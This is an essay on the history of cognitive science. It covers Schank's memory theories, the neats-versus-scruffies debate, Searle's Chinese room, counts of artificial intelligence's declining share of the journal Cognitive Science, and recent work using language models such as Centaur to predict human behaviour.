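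Psychologists looked for a direct link between competence and performance. In 1962 George Miller found that sentences needing more of Chomsky's transformations were harder to process and remember, but later studies gave mixed results. Chomsky's grammar was therefore a poor guide to how people understand sentences, as Schank had complained. The clockmaker remark still has some merit, because a program can produce the right answers by a method that people do not use. Schank's best reply was his work on memory, where he judged his theory by people's mistakes as well as by a program's answers.

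Chomsky and Schank debated at Tufts University in 1978. Lehnert, who did not attend, writes that Chomsky rejected the computational approach because he could not fit it into a satisfactory formalism, while Schank rejected the search for formalisms because the problem he wanted to solve was bigger and messier than anything the formalists would take on.

In his 1981 address to the Society, which Lehnert quotes at length, Abelson called the two sides of this division "neats" and "scruffies". Neats want things to be orderly and predictable, while scruffies take the world as it comes. Abelson credited the terms to an "unnamed but easily guessed colleague", presumably Schank, though Lehnert credits both him and Abelson. Abelson said neats complain that scruffy work on cognition is not science, and scruffies complain that neat science has nothing to do with cognition.

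Abelson leaned towards the scruffies. He compared the formal analysis of language to studying baseball through the physics of an idealised bat and ball. A physicist could learn a lot about where the ball might go, but would never discover what an inning is. He conceded that scruffies may not know how to attack the problems they consider important, and that others may find their methods sloppy. Bower and colleagues' experiments on scripts suggest that the two styles can work together, since they tested a scruffy theory with fairly neat methods.

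### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle, who had also spoken at La Jolla, used the Yale programs as his main example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued against the claims that a program like Schank's literally understands a story and that it explains how people understand one. He did not say that Schank himself was committed to either claim, and he thought his argument applied to any program.

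Searle imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions about the story, and take the symbols he returns as answers. The answers could be as good as a native speaker's, yet he would not understand a word of the story. Since he does everything that a program for answering such questions does, Searle concluded that the program does not understand the story either.

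Schank responded in *Understanding Searle*, a short commentary published with Searle's article. He mainly defended the use of programs to explain what understanding involves, and did not insist that the existing Yale programs understood stories as people do.

That was the better choice, because a program can describe a mental process without having a mind, just as meteorologists can test a theory of storms on a computer without producing any wind. Searle did not object to using computers to state and test psychological hypotheses, but he denied that the Yale programs had explained understanding. His argument is a reason not to treat a program's good answers as an explanation. Researchers can still use a program to state which knowledge people draw on when they read, and then check this against what people remember.

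### Whether intelligent machines have to be modelled on people

At the end of "Language and Memory", Schank wrote that he saw no way to build intelligent machines other than modelling people. He argued that human memory is imperfect because people break up their experiences to make general predictions. For example, a patient may forget whose waiting room he sat in but still have learned something about waiting rooms. Schank thought machines might improve on people in the distant future, but they would have to equal them first, and he meant this "very very literally". His argument gives a reason for the faults in human memory, but it does not show that every intelligent system needs the same kind of memory.

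By 1991 Schank was building educational software at Northwestern University, and visitors kept asking where the artificial intelligence was. His answer was partly "it's in the size". He argued that a program that handled five examples only showed promise, and that making it handle many more took an enormous amount of work. ATRANS, his company's program for reading messages about international bank transfers, took about thirty person-years to build, not counting the earlier work on SAM and FRUMP.

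Schank held that real intelligence requires learning, and that by this standard nobody had yet built an intelligent machine. He still thought the central problem of the field was how to represent knowledge. Chess programs that relied on brute-force search played well, but he usually did not count them as artificial intelligence because they revealed nothing about how people represent and use what they know.

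In the same paper he dismissed what he called the "magic bullet" view, that a machine could become intelligent by connecting things very efficiently, without anyone explicitly representing knowledge in it. He attributed this view to people who wrote him letters, to venture capitalists and possibly to some connectionists, who model the mind with artificial neural networks.

One of Schank's own stories should have made him more cautious. At Yale in 1974 he met a colleague whose program recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with a stored pattern. Schank decided that this was not artificial intelligence, because he thought the method was unlikely to work for a whole vocabulary. By 1991 the story bothered him, because he could now imagine a machine that stored every English word and recognised speech in the same way.

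Neural networks were already part of cognitive science when Schank spoke at La Jolla. Abrahamsen and Bechtel trace the revival of these networks to a small conference that Norman co-hosted at the same university two months earlier, in June 1979. They note that programs built from symbols and rules had made little progress in learning from experience.

Lehnert later saw a program take over much of the work of writing a dictionary. For a 1991 test on news stories about terrorism, her group at the University of Massachusetts spent about 1,500 hours building a dictionary by hand. The next year a program by her student Ellen Riloff used sample texts to propose entries in a form that people had designed, and another student needed less than eight hours to pick out the good ones. The new dictionary did 95 per cent of what the old one could do.

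The language models of 2025 and 2026 also do without that design. Their developers train large neural networks to predict text, and then to follow instructions and solve problems, without supplying scripts, primitive acts or MOPs. The models can still answer questions about almost any short story, write software and prove new theorems. Schank was therefore wrong that intelligent machines had to be built by modelling people, at least if this means starting from a theory of human memory.

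Schank's argument does not hold for language models, because their developers did not need to know how human memory works. This is true even though people wrote most of the text from which the models learn, and even if the networks may have developed something like scripts of their own. Schank was closer to the truth about how much knowledge a system needs, since the models depend on far more than anyone could have coded by hand.

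This confirms Schank's point about chess, that a machine can do well at a task without showing how people do it. Researchers who use language models to predict human behaviour still need evidence from people, as Schank did for scripts. None of this refutes his other claim, that a program can be a theory of the mind.

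## Artificial intelligence's share of the field since the founding

Artificial intelligence came first in the journal's original subtitle, and computer scientists wrote a large part of its early volumes. Their share of the journal has since fallen a long way, although the size of the drop depends on what one counts and the reasons for it are less clear.

The journal's subtitle changed several times as the editors tried to bring in other disciplines. *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society* (Schunn, Crowley and Okada, 1998) traces these changes. When the journal passed to the Society in 1980, Collins promised a broader range, including more linguistics, philosophy and neuroscience. In the mid-1980s the journal absorbed *Cognition and Brain Theory*, and for a few years the subtitle mentioned only this merger. The 1988 version replaced "language" with "linguistics",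 added neuroscience and philosophy, and listed the disciplines alphabetically. Anthropology and education were added in 1997.

These changes had little effect on who published there. In the years Schunn and colleagues sampled up to 2002, no first author came from an anthropology department, and authors from schools of education stayed below 7 per cent.

### Three counts that do not join up

Schunn and colleagues recorded only the first author's department for each article, because the journal did not print the other authors' departments. They left out editorials, commentaries and special issues. In 1998 they compared 73 articles from 1977–81 with 75 from 1984–88 and 73 from 1991–95, and in a later chapter they added 1996–97 and 2002.

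Gentner counted authors by discipline in the first two issues of 1978, 1988, 1998 and 2008. Early issues held only three to five articles each, so a few papers could change her 1978 figure substantially.

Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, used authors' own descriptions of their work. Since August 2002, anyone submitting a manuscript has been able to select as many of nine fields as they like. Gentner reports Cooper's main results.

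| Count | Unit | AI and computer science | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schunn and colleagues | First authors' departments | 41% (1977–81) | 64% (latest sample) |
| Gentner | Authors' disciplines | – | about 25% (1978), over 50% (2008) |
| Cooper | Fields named on submissions | 25.3%, later 11.6% | 78.0% (2002–06), 70.7% (2015–19) |

The third column's figures of 41, 25 and 12 per cent are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of published articles and the other two are shares of submissions. The shares also depend on whether people are counted by department or by the fields they name. Cooper's percentages add up to more than 100 because a psychologist who submits a computer simulation can tick both psychology and computer science. By department, the same person would count only as a psychologist. Around 2002, psychology's share in the same journal was 64 per cent by department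 and 78 per cent by field named.

Each count has to be considered separately. Cooper's is the strongest evidence of a fall in artificial intelligence's share, because it applies one method to many manuscripts. Schunn and colleagues found no significant shift between psychology and computer science up to 1995. The only significant change was that cognitive science departments had grown to supply almost a fifth of first authors. Of the conference authors from such departments, 68 per cent had trained as psychologists and 21 per cent as computer scientists, so counting by department understates psychology's share. Schunn and colleagues' figure of 64 per cent apparently comes from the 2002 sample, which covers a single year.

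### Newer counts

Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, examined first authors' departments from 2012 to 2022. Psychology departments accounted for 57 per cent of first authors in the journals *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* combined and 50 per cent at the Society's conference, compared with 59 per cent in *Psychological Science*, a general psychology journal. Computer science departments accounted for around 10 per cent in *Cognitive Science* and the conference proceedings.

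*Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science* (Coltheart, 2023) gives the fields named on submissions in 2020 and 2021 as shares of all the boxes ticked. Converted to shares of submissions, the figures for psychology are 68 per cent in 2020 and 62 per cent in 2021. The figures for artificial intelligence and computer science together are at most 13 and 14 per cent, and lower if some authors ticked both. The fall that Cooper found may therefore have levelled off.

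Artificial intelligence has also kept more influence on the journal's contents than these figures suggest. In 1996–97, 34 per cent of articles reported computer simulations without experiments, the same share as reported psychological experiments alone. Coltheart read all 131 papers in the 2021 volume and judged that 26 drew on artificial intelligence. That proportion, though one reader's judgement, is about twice the share of authors from computer science departments. Abburu and Mukherjee found "computational modelling" among the ten most common keywords in the cognitive science outlets but not in the psychology journals. Psychologists have evidently taken up some of the methods that Schank's generation introduced.

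### Why the share fell

Computer scientists' share of the journal fell partly because the journal grew. They wrote about 30 of the 73 articles from the first five years, or six a year. Rafael Núñez and colleagues later found that computer science accounted for 8.5 per cent of authors' affiliations. At that rate, computer scientists would have written about eleven of the 131 papers of 2021. The comparison is rough because it mixes two methods, but it suggests that psychologists supplied most of the growth and that computer scientists did not leave. Artificial intelligence itself grew enormously over the same decades, though, so the journal has received a much smaller part of that field's work.

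Schunn and colleagues point to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which formed around 1980 and gave AI researchers their own conference and publications. The timing fits their count of references. Computer science was the most cited discipline in the journal's first five years, but its share of citations fell by 40 per cent by the mid-1980s, before recovering to just over a fifth. Schank also published *Where's the AI?* in the association's magazine. But the association was more than twenty years old when Cooper's figures begin, so it can hardly explain why the share of submissions then fell by half.

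Gentner suggests that the later fall occurred because many artificial intelligence researchers now work in industry, on projects that do not require them to think about the nature of cognition. This explanation fits the dates better, although nobody seems to have tested it by checking whether the journal's authors moved to companies. A rule from the journal's founding would have strengthened the effect. Coltheart quotes Collins's 1977 editorial, which warned that the editors would be biased against descriptions of intelligent systems that gave no insight into human processing, however excellent they were. SAM easily met this rule because Schank offered it as an account of how people read. Coltheart notes that a face-recognition system for passport control falls outside the rule. Much of the engineering that made artificial intelligence a large industry does too.

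Gentner also blames reviewers who insist that every paper include an experiment on people. She thinks a good simulation or an analysis of a body of text should be publishable without one. Such reviewers may well exist, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. The journal published plenty of simulations without experiments in the late 1990s, and Cooper counted manuscripts before any reviewer had seen them. A reputation for demanding experiments could still discourage authors from submitting.

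Deliberate exclusion is less likely. Schunn and colleagues asked past editors, conference organisers and Society presidents, and most said they had tried to include other disciplines. One of the three researchers chaired the 2002 conference and saw psychology dominate it despite such efforts.

### Schank turns to education

By then Schank had moved to a different field. In 1989 he left Yale for Northwestern University, where he set up the Institute for the Learning Sciences with money from Andersen Consulting. Researchers in the learning sciences study how people learn in settings such as classrooms and workplaces, and use the results to design teaching and software. The move followed fairly naturally from Schank's theory of memory. If people understand new events through memories of earlier ones, a student should learn better by trying something and failing at it than by listening to a lecture,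 and a computer can simulate situations for the student to fail in.

The new field soon had its own outlets. Janet Kolodner, a former doctoral student of Schank's at Yale, founded the *Journal of the Learning Sciences* in 1991. Schunn and colleagues list it among the usual outlets for cognitive science about education, which may explain why adding "education" to the subtitle of *Cognitive Science* in 1997 made no difference. They describe a set of "micro cognitive sciences", each combining two or three disciplines and publishing in its own journals. In their account, the Society's journal and conference mainly serve the original combination of psychology and computer science.

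Collins also went into research on education and taught at Northwestern, so two of the journal's three founding editors ended up putting much of their effort into a neighbouring field. Their moves are weak evidence about artificial intelligence as a whole, but they show that researchers could leave the journal's core subject and still study the mind.

### Did cognitive science fail?

In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Núñez and colleagues complained that the field had remained a collection of collaborating disciplines. According to Coltheart's summary of their evidence, fewer than 10 per cent of author affiliations in *Cognitive Science* after 2000 were with cognitive science departments or programmes, while more than half were with psychology. They also mapped the journals that *Cognitive Science* cites and that cite it, for 2000, 2007 and 2014. The number of journals on the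 map fell by 23 per cent, and computer science journals disappeared from it.

Another study of the journal's references gives this picture some support. In *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012) analysed the sources cited by 904 documents from 1980 to 2011. They describe an interdisciplinary space being built in the 1980s, an interdisciplinary orientation in the 1990s and a return to cognitive psychology in the 2000s.

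Gentner accepted that the field has no unified theory but denied that the founders had wanted one or that lacking one is a failure. She compared cognitive scientists to speakers of six languages who meet to solve a common problem. They are unlikely to merge their languages into a new one, but each can learn one or two of the others.

Her best example is connectionism. The field's early theories assumed that the mind works with symbols, yet the journal and conference accepted connectionist papers in the 1980s, amid fierce arguments. A field with one settled theory would probably have rejected those papers, along with the line of research that led to today's language models.

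Gentner has the better case about the founders' intentions, given the journal's first subtitle and the replies she received from Norman and Collins. Cooper agrees that many early researchers never intended to create one coherent field. Goel (2019) disagrees, saying in *A Cognitive Reformation* that the field began as multidisciplinary with the goal of becoming interdisciplinary over time. Even if Gentner is right about the history, a field that depends on exchange between disciplines needs more than one strong discipline, and she agrees with Núñez and colleagues that psychology has become far too dominant.

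Coltheart disagrees with that last point. He argues that work counts as cognitive science only if it draws on cognitive psychology and at least one other discipline, so psychology belongs at the centre. By his reading, every paper in the 2021 volume drew on cognitive psychology, but 41 per cent drew on only one discipline. He challenges critics to name any cognitive science that does not use findings from cognitive psychology. Schank's early work comes close, since cognitive psychologists tested scripts only after he and Abelson had proposed them. If the journal had applied Coltheart's definition strictly in 1977, it might have rejected some of the work that psychologists later tested.

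### Language models as models of people

Since 2025 artificial intelligence has returned to the study of the mind in a form the founders did not foresee. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced the model Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. To build it, they rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text, including what each participant saw and chose. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further to predict those choices. The training left the original network unchanged and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the network's size.

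The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by the probability it gave to their actual choices. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, the typical probability was about 64 per cent for Centaur, 57 per cent for existing cognitive models built for particular tasks, and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

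It also did well on some tasks outside its training data, including a familiar learning task retold with magic carpets in place of spaceships and a three-option gambling task on which the specialised model did badly. On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training, the typical probability was much lower, at about 19 per cent, though still above Llama's 15.

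In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) questioned whether Centaur understands the tasks. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they replaced the instructions of multiple-choice questions with "Please choose option A". A model that understood would choose A. Centaur did not reliably do so, and they concluded that it has a fundamental problem with following instructions. Ding compared it to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. A model like this can score highly without understanding the tasks if the test questions allow the same tricks as the practice questions.

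This objection is strongest against the test on held-out participants, who did the same experiments as the people in the training data. It is weaker against the results on new tasks, though these were still broadly similar laboratory tasks. A news report in Science (2025) mentions that other sceptics found Centaur could recall far more digits than any person could and respond with superhuman reaction times.

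*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises the more basic objection that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and so cannot lead to a theory of cognition. Schank had said much the same about chess programs. A model that predicts well can still help researchers develop a theory by showing how much of people's behaviour is predictable. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes one such use, in which researchers keep revising a simple, readable model of a task until it predicts almost as well as Centaur.

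A system called GeCCo uses a language model to write cognitive theories as short computer programs. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that these programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade models. This is close to Schank's idea that a program can be a theory of the mind, except that a language model now writes the program, which is kept or rejected based on experimental data.

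At the Society's 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro, researchers from Princeton presented work on using language model agents to discover psychological representations automatically (Princeton University, 2026). The theme for 2027 is "Human Cognition in the Age of AI", according to *Marta Kryven has been selected to serve as Conference Co-Chair of CogSci 2027* (A2I2, 2026). The counts of authors and submissions stop in 2022, before this work began. A count by department would also leave out some of it, because a psychologist who builds a study around a language model still counts as a psychologist.
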